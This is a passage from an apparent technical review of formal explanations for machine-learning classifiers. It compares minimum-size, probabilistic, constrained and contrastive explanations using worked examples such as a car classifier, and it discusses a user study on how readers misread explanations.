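Among neural networks, minimum-size explanations have become practical for neural additive models. Such a model gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up their outputs, much as the car classifier adds up its coefficients. The method for linear classifiers, which frees the features with the smallest drops first, therefore still works. But the drops are harder to find, because each feature contributes a curve instead of a fixed list of coefficients, and calculating the drop requires finding the curve's lowest point within the ball.

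Bassan and colleagues avoid computing the lowest points exactly, because they only need to know the order of the drops. Their method has three steps:

1. For each feature, a verifier, which is a program that proves limits on a network's output, finds a range that must contain the lowest point. It then narrows the range by repeatedly cutting it in half.
2. When the ranges no longer overlap, the program ranks the features by drop.
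3. A binary search finds how many features from the low end of the ranking can be free at once. With 23 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model, whereas deletion takes 23.

On the loan repayment data, the method took 133 seconds per explanation, compared with 408 for deletion in a good order. On the creditworthiness data, it was slower than deletion (318 seconds versus 250) but found explanations with 5.6 features instead of 9.5.

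The team also tried replacing the proofs with samples, testing 1,000 evenly spaced inputs each time. For loan repayment, sampling reduced the average explanation from 3.8 features to 2.7 and the time to five seconds. However, only 31% of the sampled explanations were sufficient. The others were shorter because the samples had missed values that could change the class.

Ordinary networks need a different approach because they don't split into one part per feature. Bassan and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed for each check by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces a range for each class score, and this range always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

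One example is a network with three inputs and two classes. With the second and third inputs fixed, the original network scores class 1 between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. Merging three neurons into one widens these ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. They still don't overlap, so the smaller network also proves that class 2 wins. With only the third input fixed, the smaller network's ranges are 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap and so don't prove which class wins. The program then splits the merged neuron into two. The new ranges are 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that the third input is sufficient by itself.

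When a check on the small network fails, the program looks for an input that seems to change the class and runs it on the original network. If the class really changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, and the program refines the small network and repeats the check. This reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from six and a half hours to just under three for traffic signs.

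FAME, the method by Boumazouza and colleagues, is designed to free many pixels at once. Its main competitor, VeriX+, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an exact solver to test batches of pixels in an order chosen beforehand. FAME instead calculates a budget for each other class, which is how far that class's score must rise to overtake the predicted class's, according to a simple bound on the network's output. Each freed pixel uses up part of every budget in the worst case, and a group of pixels can be freed together if their total stays within every budget.

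The car classifier had only one budget, its score, so sorting the drops was enough. A classifier for ten digits has nine budgets, and finding the largest group of pixels that fits them all is an NP-hard problem. As a shortcut, FAME repeatedly frees the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Suppose there are two budgets, 10 and 20. If one pixel uses 2 and 8, a second uses 7 and 4, and a third uses 3 and 3, their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%, so FAME frees the third pixel first. FAME also limits how many further pixels can vary at once, which tightens the bounds and often reveals more pixels to free. VeriX+ can then remove any redundant pixels left in the explanation.

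For the convolutional digit network, this combination reduced the average explanation from 160 pixels to 114 and the time from 57 seconds to 34. For the fully connected traffic sign network, it cut the time from 56 seconds to 9, but the explanations grew from 313 pixels to 333. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller than those of VeriX+, but the traffic sign result contradicts this. Both programs produce subset-minimal explanations, but neither is guaranteed to find the smallest one.

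FAME's explanations can be smaller than subset-minimal ones, even when they may still contain redundant pixels. For the convolutional traffic sign network, FAME alone found explanations averaging 322 pixels in seven seconds, while VeriX+ alone took 185 seconds and averaged 338 pixels.

On a deeper network for small colour photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated tightening removed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation in about 32 minutes. The average for the complete procedure is lower, at 241 pixels, although its extra stage should only be able to remove more, possibly because the two averages cover different sets of photographs. In both cases, more than half the pixels remain on average, and there is no proof that all of them are needed.

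### Smaller than what?

A percentage reduction means little without its baseline, which is most often the full list of features. Using the same program, the same kind of classifier and the same full guarantee, Fernandes and Rocha achieved a 68% reduction for digits but only 28% for the vertebral column data. The digit explanations still contain 253 pixels, while the vertebral column explanations contain about four of the original six measurements. The larger reduction therefore leaves a reader with about 60 times as many features to deal with.

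The percentage reduction also depends on what the explanation is compared with. For one digit on which the classifier abstained, the explanation had 417 pixels, which is 47% smaller than the whole image but only 16% smaller than the earlier program's 495-pixel explanation.

A method looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. On the loan repayment data, the minimum-size explanations for neural additive models were 70% smaller than those from a deletion algorithm that went through the features in a fixed order unrelated to their importance. With an order based on sensitivity, deletion reached 3.82 features, compared with the minimum of 3.76, so almost all of the apparent gain came from the poor order. On the breast cancer data, deletion took about 635 seconds on average, even though the experiments had a limit of 600 seconds. Many of those runs were probably cut off early, so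 some of the difference between deletion's 16 features and the minimum-size method's four may be because deletion had not finished.

The largest reductions in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* appear because the explanations were measured before the methods had finished. After 100 seconds, abstraction had reduced the digit explanations to 204 pixels, half as many as ordinary deletion had left. Both methods produce exactly the same explanation if they run to completion, so the 50% reduction reflects only a difference in speed.

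Minimal formal explanations are usually longer than heuristic ones. For spam, Anchors listed an average of 1.2 features, while the minimum-size formal explanations listed 28.2. Anchors accepts a set of conditions once it estimates that at least 95% of matching inputs receive the predicted class. In the credit card data, nearly all transactions belong to one class, so a rule with no conditions often passes, and the average explanation contained 0.19 features. For images, Bassan and colleagues found that between 3% and 25% of Anchors' explanations were sufficient near the instance, depending on the dataset. Formal explanations are longer partly because they guarantee sufficiency, which Anchors does not.

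Some reported percentages measure the number of rules rather than the length of an explanation. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, study classifiers for items in a network, such as documents that cite one another. They combine the explanations of many items into general rules, and report up to 83.8% fewer rules than another method. Their individual explanations list only words that are present in the documents. The guarantee covers removing words but not adding new ones, which is another way to get shorter explanations by letting less change.

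None of the studies that supplied the sizes in the table reports a test on people. They evaluate explanations by size and computing time, and some also check how often competing methods' explanations are sufficient. Fernandes and Rocha nevertheless write that minimum size "significantly enhances interpretability". Boumazouza and colleagues consider a smaller explanation "strictly better" as long as it remains sufficient. They treat size as the only way to compare formal explanations, since all of them come with a proof. Size is a workable measure for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't show how an explanation affects readers.

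## What is given up to make explanations smaller still?

Removing any feature from a minimum-size explanation breaks its guarantee, so the only way to shorten explanations further is to guarantee less. Proponents want shorter explanations because they see length as a problem. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls the "often unwieldy size of explanations" an important limitation of formal methods. It takes its limit from Miller's seven items, plus or minus two, and some of its tests aim for at most nine, seven or four features. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) credits Miller with the view that an explanation of more than nine features is probably too large. Miller was writing about memory and perceptual judgement, not explanations of classifiers.

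### Allowing exceptions

An abductive explanation fails if a single input matches it and gets a different class. A probabilistic explanation allows some exceptions. Call the instance v, its class c and the set of features X, as before, and choose a threshold δ between 0 and 1. The set X passes when

(number of inputs that match v on X and get class c) ÷ (number of inputs that match v on X) ≥ δ.

The fraction on the left is the precision of X. Setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary guarantee. If δ is 0.95, up to one in twenty matching inputs may get a different class.

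Maruf and colleagues' explanation for the expensive car in the earlier example uses only two features, four seats and medium safety. It is attractive because it is a third as long as the explanation that guarantees the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier accepts 85 of the 100 training cars with both values, so that the pair passes at a threshold of 0.85 on those cars. Its worst-case score is still −2.50, so the owner of another four-seater with medium safety can conclude only that the classifier probably accepts it. Two owners whose cars match the explanation could get opposite answers, like the loan applicants Bessie and Clive.

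Under a probabilistic guarantee, further facts about a matching car can also undermine the conclusion, which a full guarantee rules out. For example, a reader who learns that the car has a very high price should become less sure that the classifier accepts it.

The precision depends on which inputs are counted. The car example counts training cars, but the formula counts every combination of values equally, including ones that nobody has. Subercaseaux and colleagues also count this way, yet they say a 0.95 explanation of a refused loan means that the bank would refuse 95% of applicants with the same profile. That follows only if real applicants are spread evenly over all the combinations.

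One of their own examples is a linear classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. A yes on the first adds 1,000 points, a yes on any other adds one, and the classifier answers yes at 1,250 points or more. For an input with yes everywhere, the full guarantee needs the first feature and any 250 others. The first feature alone has a precision above 0.999999, because if coin tosses decided the other 999 features, about 500 would come up yes, and almost never fewer than 250.

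But suppose the features record which words occur in an email. Most emails contain only a small part of the vocabulary, so nearly every real email with the first word would score below 1,250 points, and the one-feature explanation would be wrong about it.

Size can also be sensitive to the threshold. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.999999 to 1 multiplies the length by 251. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that even a small change in δ can multiply the length by an arbitrarily large factor, given enough features.

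### When removing a feature helps

Allowing exceptions makes it harder to check that an explanation is minimal. Under a full guarantee, fixing more features never hurts, so a program only has to try removing each feature once. Precision can go either way. In another example from the same paper, a classifier computes

5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅

from five features that are each 0 or 1, and answers yes when the result is at least 5. The instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) scores 6. Fixing x₁ and x₂ gives a precision of 3/8. Dropping x₂ raises it to 1/2, because the instance's x₂ is 0, and freeing it lets other inputs gain a point. At a threshold of 1/2, the pair fails but x₁ alone passes.

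A program can't stop when no single feature can be removed, because removing several together might still work. For an explanation with ten features, there could be 1,023 smaller sets to check instead of ten. Each check is also harder, because the program has to count exceptions rather than find one. Even for linear classifiers, whose ordinary explanations can be found with little more than sorting, no known algorithm computes the exact precision in polynomial time.

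Izza and colleagues therefore use locally minimal explanations, which meet the threshold but would miss it if any one feature were removed. The deletion algorithm finds them if a precision check replaces the proof. These explanations can still contain features that aren't needed to meet the threshold. Suppose a classifier has two features, each red, blue or green, and outputs yes when both are red or neither is. For an input with two reds, fixing both features gives a precision of 1, fixing one gives 1/3 and fixing none gives 5/9. At a threshold of 1/2, the pair is locally minimal because removing either feature lowers the precision to 1/3, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

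Such cases seem to be rare. In the 2022 tests on decision trees and decision diagrams, Izza and colleagues found that at least 94% of locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal on every dataset. For linear classifiers with yes/no features, Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that all locally minimal explanations are subset-minimal if the features vary independently.

They also found a polynomial-time method for getting the smallest probabilistic explanation of a linear classifier, but the threshold is slightly uncertain. The program draws it at random from a narrow range around the requested value, such as 0.94 to 0.96, because some exact values could make the computation very slow. The result is theoretical so far, and they say the method already takes a lot of computation for 500 features, even with a range of 0.1 on either side.

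### How much shorter?

Izza and colleagues computed minimum-size explanations at several thresholds in 2022. A threshold of 1 is the full guarantee.

| Data | Features | Classifier | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57 | decision tree | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Income | 12 | decision tree | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | decision tree | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Letters | 16 | decision tree | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
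| Lending | 9 | decision diagram | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | decision diagram | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Allowing exceptions in 10% of cases shortens the spam explanation by two thirds but removes less than half a feature from the tic-tac-toe one. The method helps most when a few features almost determine the class and the rest matter only for unusual combinations, but it can remove little when every feature matters for many inputs.

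Random forests show the same contrast. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023), a threshold of 0.95 reduced the average explanation from 12.3 features to 3.2 for a German credit dataset, and from 21.5 to 2.9 for radar signals. For an artificial dataset built around whether a count is odd or even, the average fell only from 6.8 to 6.4. If a classifier has learned such a rule, freeing even one relevant feature lowers the precision to a half.

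Some explanations can also remain long even when the average is short. For a naive Bayes classifier trained on chess data, the 2022 tests aimed for at most seven features. At a threshold of 0.90, the average fell from 12.1 features to 4.9, but 36% of the explanations still had more than seven. In those cases, the reduction would not help people who find long explanations hard to follow.

For random forests, the 2023 method estimates precision by sampling, which weakens the guarantee again. By the formula Izza and colleagues use, an estimate needs 738 samples to be within five percentage points of the true precision with 95% confidence. A reader who asked for a precision of 0.95 may therefore get an explanation whose true precision is 0.90, and has a small chance of getting one with even lower precision. For neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, Izza and colleagues used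 a more rigorous counting method and a threshold of 0.99. Explanations for telling 0 from 8 shrank from 29 pixels to 10, but the average time rose from half a second to almost six minutes, and 11 of 100 runs timed out.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

Another way to shorten explanations is to keep the proof but apply it only to inputs that can occur, which requires deciding which inputs those are. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a program searches the training data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". The solver then ignores any input that breaks a rule.

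This reduced the average size of the smallest explanations from 7.5 features to 3.0 for a binarized neural network that predicts income from census data. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, the average fell only from 2.0 to 1.8 on lending data. One neural network explanation shrank from 17 features to 2.

In a simplified example from the study, a classifier applies three rules in order. It predicts a high income for anyone married, a low income for any remaining man whose relationship is not "husband", and a high income for everyone else. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man who lives outside a family. To guarantee that prediction, an explanation must include his marital status, relationship and sex. If the solver assumes that all men living outside a family are separated, the explanation can leave out marital status, but it then no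 longer guarantees the prediction. A married man who lives apart from his family also matches the shorter explanation, and the classifier predicts a high income for him.

The rules were over 99% accurate on average on data kept out of the search. But the program found almost 2,000 rules per dataset, and the guarantee doesn't cover a new person who breaks any one of them. People who break a rule are unusual, and they may have particular reason to ask how the classifier treated them.

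A reader needs the rules as well as the features to know whom the guarantee covers. The program can list the rules behind each explanation, but the feature count doesn't include them. In the recidivism data, more than a quarter of the useful rules had over five parts, so the rules could take longer to read than the explanation.

Constraints can also produce explanations that are correct but bizarre. Suppose a classifier approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria, and an applicant meets only the first two. If the constraint is that everyone who fails the third criterion meets the other two, then "fails the third criterion" is a sufficient explanation for the approval, even though failing it counts against the applicant. The study uses an abstract version of this case to show that constraints can create explanations unrelated to the original ones.

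In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) remove such explanations by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs an explanation applies to. They discard an explanation if another sufficient one covers all the same inputs and more. In the example, "fails the third criterion" covers one possible combination. "Meets the first criterion" is also sufficient under the rule and covers that combination and two others, so it replaces the strange explanation.

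Comparing coverage can greatly reduce the number of explanations. In one example with 21 yes/no features, the last feature is yes exactly when at least ten of the others are, and the classifier copies the last feature. Under this constraint, an input with yes everywhere has 184,757 abductive explanations: the last feature alone, or any ten of the other twenty. Only the last feature remains after their coverage is compared.

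But an explanation with wider coverage can be longer. If a bank accepts everyone who is over 18 and employed, and all police officers are both, then "police officer" is enough to explain an officer's approval. The coverage test discards it in favour of "over 18 and employed", which is longer but applies to more people and is closer to the bank's rule.

Cooper and Amgoud prove that the test generally makes explanations harder to compute. A program can save time by checking only the inputs in a dataset, but the explanations may then contradict one another. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a classifier separates mammals from other animals. If the explanation for a mouse is that it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for an eagle is that it lays eggs, then a platypus matches both, but a dataset without a platypus would not reveal the conflict.

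### Guaranteeing confidence as well

An ordinary abductive explanation guarantees that every input matching it gets the same class, but the classifier may be much less confident about some of those inputs. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) proposes explanations that also guarantee a minimum confidence. These need more features than ordinary ones.

For example, the cheap car's score of 3.75 gives a confidence of 98%, because this kind of classifier turns a score S into a confidence of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). The car's shortest explanation lists the price, seats and safety rating. If every other feature takes its worst value, the score falls to 0.25 and the confidence to 56%. To guarantee a confidence of at least 80%, the score has to stay above about 1.39. The doors and boot can still vary, but the maintenance cost has to be fixed, so the explanation grows from three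 features to four.

Chagas and colleagues tested boosted trees on four datasets, requiring every input that matched an explanation to keep at least 25%, 50% or 75% of the explained instance's score. The table below shows how the average number of features rose for instances in the positive class. Its last two columns give the average confidence that the explanations guaranteed.

| Data | Features | Class only | 25% of score | 50% | 75% | Confidence, class only | Confidence, 75% |
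|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 10 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 59% | 81% |
| Income | 14 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 58% | 84% |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 62% | 99% |
| Spam | 57 | 13.3 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 19.1 | 52% | 89% |

In the spam data, the classifier's confidence averaged 92% on the explained instances, but their ordinary explanations guaranteed only 52%. A reader who assumed the classifier was that confident about every matching email would be badly mistaken.

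Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest, but they measure it against the total number of features in the dataset. The 5.9 extra features for spam are about 10% of the 57 available, but they make the explanations 44% longer. For mushrooms, the explanations more than double in length.

The stronger guarantee does not always require a larger explanation. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the program found another explanation of the same size with a higher minimum confidence. The search is also simpler than for probabilistic explanations. Fixing another feature can never lower the minimum confidence, so the deletion algorithm still gives a subset-minimal result. But the confidence is the classifier's own estimate, so a guaranteed confidence of 89% does not mean that 89% of the predictions are right.

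### Giving up the proof

Heuristic explanations come with no proof that they are sufficient. The study of background knowledge measured how often they were, using 62 versions of 24 datasets. LIME and SHAP score every feature, so the researchers counted only the features whose scores supported the decision. The table shows the average percentage of sufficient explanations, first over all inputs and then over inputs that obey the rules from the training data.

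| Method | Inputs | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | all | 6% | 38% | 8% |
| LIME | obeying the rules | 31% | 61% | 48% |
| SHAP | all | 49% | 73% | 59% |
| SHAP | obeying the rules | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Anchors | all | 24% | 14% | 7% |
| Anchors | obeying the rules | 74% | 73% | 70% |

Much of the apparent error therefore came from inputs that probably never occur. Someone who accepts the rules could rely on most of the SHAP explanations, at least to identify which features are sufficient.

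That success is little evidence of how concise they are. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a method can improve its score by listing more features. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* reports that the "vast majority" of the correct explanations from all three methods were not minimal, and that many were much longer than necessary. Readers therefore can't infer that every feature in one of these explanations matters.

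Anchors, which researchers have also tested with people, allows exceptions by design, so it can fail a test of full sufficiency while working as intended. But it often missed its own 95% precision target. In the 2022 decision tree tests, Izza and colleagues gave it samples in which every combination of values was equally likely, matching how they measured precision. Its average precision was still below 95% on six of seven datasets.

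On the spam data in those tests, Anchors explanations averaged 28 features with 65% precision, while probabilistic explanations with a threshold of 0.90 averaged 2.4 features with 92% precision. With the linear spam classifier that Fernandes and Rocha tested, Anchors gave much shorter explanations than the formal method, but the formal explanations there allowed no exceptions. Neither result shows that one method is generally more concise.

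Comparing the sizes of explanations means little unless their guarantees match. The explanation for the expensive car needs six features if it must hold for every combination of values, five if we assume two-seaters don't exist, and two if holding for 85% of the training cars is enough. An experiment that gave some people the six-feature explanation and others the two-feature one would change both the length and what readers can validly conclude, so it could not show which change made one group do better or worse.

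## What does a minimal explanation leave unsaid, and do readers notice?

Readers can validly conclude less from a minimal explanation than the list of features may suggest. Suppose the owner of the cheap car from the earlier example learns that the classifier finds it acceptable because it has five doors, four seats, a big boot and high safety. This is one of the car's four abductive explanations. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) interprets such a list as a logical rule that if a car has these four values, then it is acceptable. The rule has no "else" part, so the owner can't use it to work out how the classifier would classify a car that doesn't have all four values.

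The table lists some conclusions the owner might draw. As before, a feature's drop is how much the car's score would fall if that feature took its worst value.

| Conclusion | Does it follow from the explanation? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Any car with these four values is acceptable, whatever its price | yes | yes |
| With two seats, this car would be unacceptable | no | yes, it would score −0.49 |
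| With two doors, this car would be unacceptable | no | no, it would score 2.96 |
| The doors matter more than the price | no | no, their drops are 0.79 and 2.05 |
| A big boot is better than a small one | no | yes, by 1.06 points |

The car would lose its classification if it had two seats but not if it had two doors, yet seats and doors look equally important in the list. A reader who takes all four values as requirements, like the reader in the admissions example, makes an error that logicians call denying the antecedent. The price is missing from the list because the other four features happen to be enough without it, even though its drop is larger than those of the doors and boot combined.

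The list also doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against the decision. The explanation for the expensive car included its high price, which lowered its score, alongside the seats and safety rating that raised it.

### How many cars does an explanation cover?

Shorter explanations usually have wider coverage. The price, the maintenance cost and the number of doors have four possible values each, and the other three features have three each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 possible cars, which is also the number of cars in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Car Evaluation* (1997), a public dataset with the same features. An explanation covers every combination of values of the features it leaves out:

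| Explanation | Features left out | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| price, seats, safety | maintenance, doors, boot | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |
| doors, boot, seats, safety | price, maintenance | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| maintenance, boot, seats, safety | price, doors | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| maintenance, doors, seats, safety | price, boot | 4 × 3 = 12 |

The three-feature explanation covers at least three times as many cars as any of the others. The four-feature explanations also differ in coverage. The number of doors has four possible values and boot size has three, so requiring a particular number of doors rules out a larger share of cars than requiring a particular boot size.

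Removing a condition from a list can never reduce its coverage, as Cooper and Amgoud point out. But when neither of two lists contains all of the other's conditions, which one covers more depends on how common the values are. Suppose a dealer has 100 cars with four seats and high safety, of which ten have a low price and 40 have five doors and a big boot. The three-feature explanation then covers ten cars and the four-feature one covers 40. Someone who wants to know how widely a reason applies needs this count as well as the list.

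### One explanation out of billions

The owner also can't tell from the list that there are three other explanations, or that another program might have returned one of them instead.

Four explanations is a small number. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove that an instance can have exponentially many, even if the classifier is a decision tree that asks only a few questions. To see how this happens, imagine a tree that never asks about the same feature twice. Its first question leads to one of two smaller trees, and both would give the instance the same class. There are two ways to guarantee that class:

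- Fix the answer to the first question, and add an explanation from the smaller tree it leads to.
- Leave the first question open, and combine an explanation from one smaller tree with an explanation from the other.

If each smaller tree has k explanations, the whole tree has k + k². A tree that tests a single feature has one explanation. Adding one level at a time raises the number to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The last tree has 63 features but tests only six of them on any instance.

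Audemard and colleagues prove that there can be exponentially many minimum-size explanations too, so looking only at those doesn't solve the problem. For one picture of a handwritten digit, they counted 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations and showed two that differ in many pixels. They conclude that a single explanation is not informative enough and that people could hardly make sense of the full set.

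### Necessary and relevant features

One way to summarise the full set is to sort the features. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation of the instance, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. For the cheap car, the seats and safety rating are necessary. The price, maintenance cost, doors and boot are relevant but not necessary, and no feature is irrelevant.

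Some decisions have no necessary features. One example in the same paper is a classifier with four features that answers yes when at least two of the first three are yes. If all four are yes, any two of the first three are an explanation, so none of those three is necessary. The fourth is irrelevant because the classifier ignores it.

The program needs only one query to check whether a feature is necessary. It frees that feature, keeps the others fixed and tests whether the class can change. The seats are necessary because their drop of 4.24 is larger than the car's score of 3.75, but the price is not, because its drop is only 2.05.

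Relevance is harder to check, because a feature that makes no difference by itself may still matter in combination with others. Huang and colleagues prove that checking relevance is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, even though finding a single explanation is easy. For decision trees, a program can find all the relevant features in polynomial time.

A minimal explanation can leave out a sensitive feature that was relevant to the decision. If a bank explains a refusal without mentioning the applicant's sex, the program may have left sex out only because it tried removing that feature before others. To show that sex was irrelevant, the bank would need a separate proof that no minimal explanation includes it.

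The word "necessary" can mislead readers too. Every explanation for the cheap car includes its four seats, because the car would be unacceptable with two. But with more than four, it would score 3.55 and still be acceptable. A feature can therefore be necessary to every explanation even though some of its other values would leave the class unchanged.

### The link to contrastive explanations

Contrastive explanations answer the owner's question about what could change the decision. The cheap car has five:

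- seats
- safety
- price, doors and boot
- price, maintenance and doors
- price, maintenance and boot

Each is a minimal set of features whose worst values together would make the car unacceptable. Price and maintenance cost are not enough by themselves, because their worst values would lower the score by 3.70, leaving it just above zero.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Conversely, any set of features that does this is sufficient, because changing the features outside it can't change the class. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

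Two of the sets for the cheap car contain only one feature each, the seats and the safety rating, so every abductive explanation must include both. Adding the price covers the other three sets and gives the shortest explanation. Without the price, an explanation needs two of maintenance, doors and boot, which can be chosen in three ways. Together, these are the four explanations listed earlier.

A complete list of abductive explanations therefore contains the same information as a complete list of contrastive ones, but one list can be much easier to produce. Audemard and colleagues show that a program can find all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree in polynomial time, even when there are too many abductive explanations to list.

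A contrastive explanation is also incomplete, because it lists features to change but not which new values would change the decision. According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), when an instance stops meeting the condition in such an explanation, either the decision changes or it stays the same for a different reason. For example, a version of the cheap car with more than four seats remains acceptable, but none of the original four explanations applies to it.

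Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose a stronger kind of explanation that guarantees a change of class. It specifies new values for some features and lists any others that have to stay as they are. Adapting one of their examples, suppose a bank approves anyone who owns a house, or who has both an income and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has only an income. The contrastive explanations are {guarantor} and {house}. Buying a house would guarantee approval whatever happened to the other two features. Finding a guarantor would guarantee it only if the applicant kept the income, so the stronger explanation has to include both the guarantor and the income.

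### Filling the gaps makes explanations longer

In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), choosing the best explanation to show a user is still described as a challenge. For the cheap car, these are some of the options:

| What the owner sees | Features listed, counting repeats | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| the shortest abductive explanation | 3 | one guarantee |
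| the same, with seats and safety marked as necessary | 3 | which features every guarantee needs |
| the same, plus the contrastive explanation {seats} | 4 | one feature that could change the decision |
| a score for every relevant feature | 6, plus 6 numbers | how often each feature occurs in the explanations |
| all five contrastive explanations | 11 | every minimal set that could change the decision |
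| all four abductive explanations | 15 | every minimal guarantee |

The complete lists are longer than the car's full description, which has only six features. Marking the necessary features is the smallest addition, because they already appear in whichever explanation the program returns.

In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) score each feature by the share of an instance's abductive explanations that include it. In one example, a classifier predicts a low income for a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week. The prediction has two explanations, {education, hours} and {education, marital status}, so education scores 100%, while hours and marital status score 50% each. LIME and SHAP both gave some importance to a feature that neither explanation includes. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that even exact Shapley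 values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, so approximation is not the only cause of this problem.

For the cheap car, the seats and safety rating each score 100%; maintenance, doors and boot each score 50%; and the price scores 25%. The price again ranks below the doors, although it has a larger effect. Yu and colleagues also propose a version that gives short explanations more weight by dividing each appearance by the explanation's length. This narrows the gap, but the price (8.3%) still ranks below the doors (12.5%). According to *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), the two scores are equivalent to the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, which game theorists use to measure the power of coalition members.

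The arithmetic is correct in both versions, but a reader who takes the score as a measure of influence will draw the wrong conclusion. Yu and colleagues say the score is fairly easy to explain even to non-experts, because it is simply a percentage of explanations. That may be true of the definition, but people might still read the percentage as the size of a feature's effect, and the paper's comparisons with LIME and SHAP don't test whether they do.

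Exact scores also require the complete set of explanations, so Yu and colleagues approximate the scores by stopping the search early. They found it faster to search for contrastive explanations and collect the abductive ones that the search also produces.

There is little evidence that contrastive additions improve understanding. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions, describes an earlier experiment on self-driving vehicles. People who saw contrastive explanations didn't understand the vehicles significantly better than people who saw "why" explanations, but were better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss. The experiment tested explanations of the vehicles' behaviour, not minimal sets of features.

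### Do readers notice what is missing?

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people recognise the limits of an explanation. They recruited 200 people in the UK through an online platform, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The classifiers in the study predicted whether someone had a high risk of a disease, given seven health measurements. About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, which used only three of the measurements. The rest saw explanations of a logistic regression model, a linear classifier like the one for cars, which used all seven.

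Each person saw four types of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes with two features, while the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse a person's prediction
- the whole model, as a tree diagram or an equation with a table of coefficients

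For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For the map, the statement that could not be settled was that body mass index and glucose were the most influential of all seven factors in the person's result. The map showed only those two factors, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

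The table shows how many people answered correctly. The figures marked "about" are estimates worked out from the study's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Information given | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| whole model | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. For three of the four types, people did worse than this on missing information, so they tended to believe that the explanation had answered the question rather than being unsure. People who were good at reading the given information were no better at noticing what was missing.

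The evidence only partly supports Xuan and colleagues' general conclusion that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. The map and the bar chart fit this description, and participants also rated them easiest to understand. But on missing information, they did not do significantly worse than the whole model, which people found hardest to understand. Counterfactuals did significantly better than all three. Each type was also tested with its own statements, so some of the differences may come from how tempting a particular statement was.

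The participants were overconfident in some of their misreadings. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence fell from 72 for statements about given information to 67 for statements about missing information, while their accuracy fell much further. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't when the information was given, but less confident when it was missing. This reversal was significant for the bar chart and the whole model, but not for the map or the counterfactual, so overconfidence didn't simply increase with readability.

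Some wrong answers may also reflect outside knowledge. One statement about the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart showed only how much each feature mattered, not in which direction, so people who agreed might have misread it or relied on what they already believed about diabetes. Real users of a medical or lending classifier have prior beliefs too, so they could make the same mistake, and a warning about the chart's limits might not prevent it.

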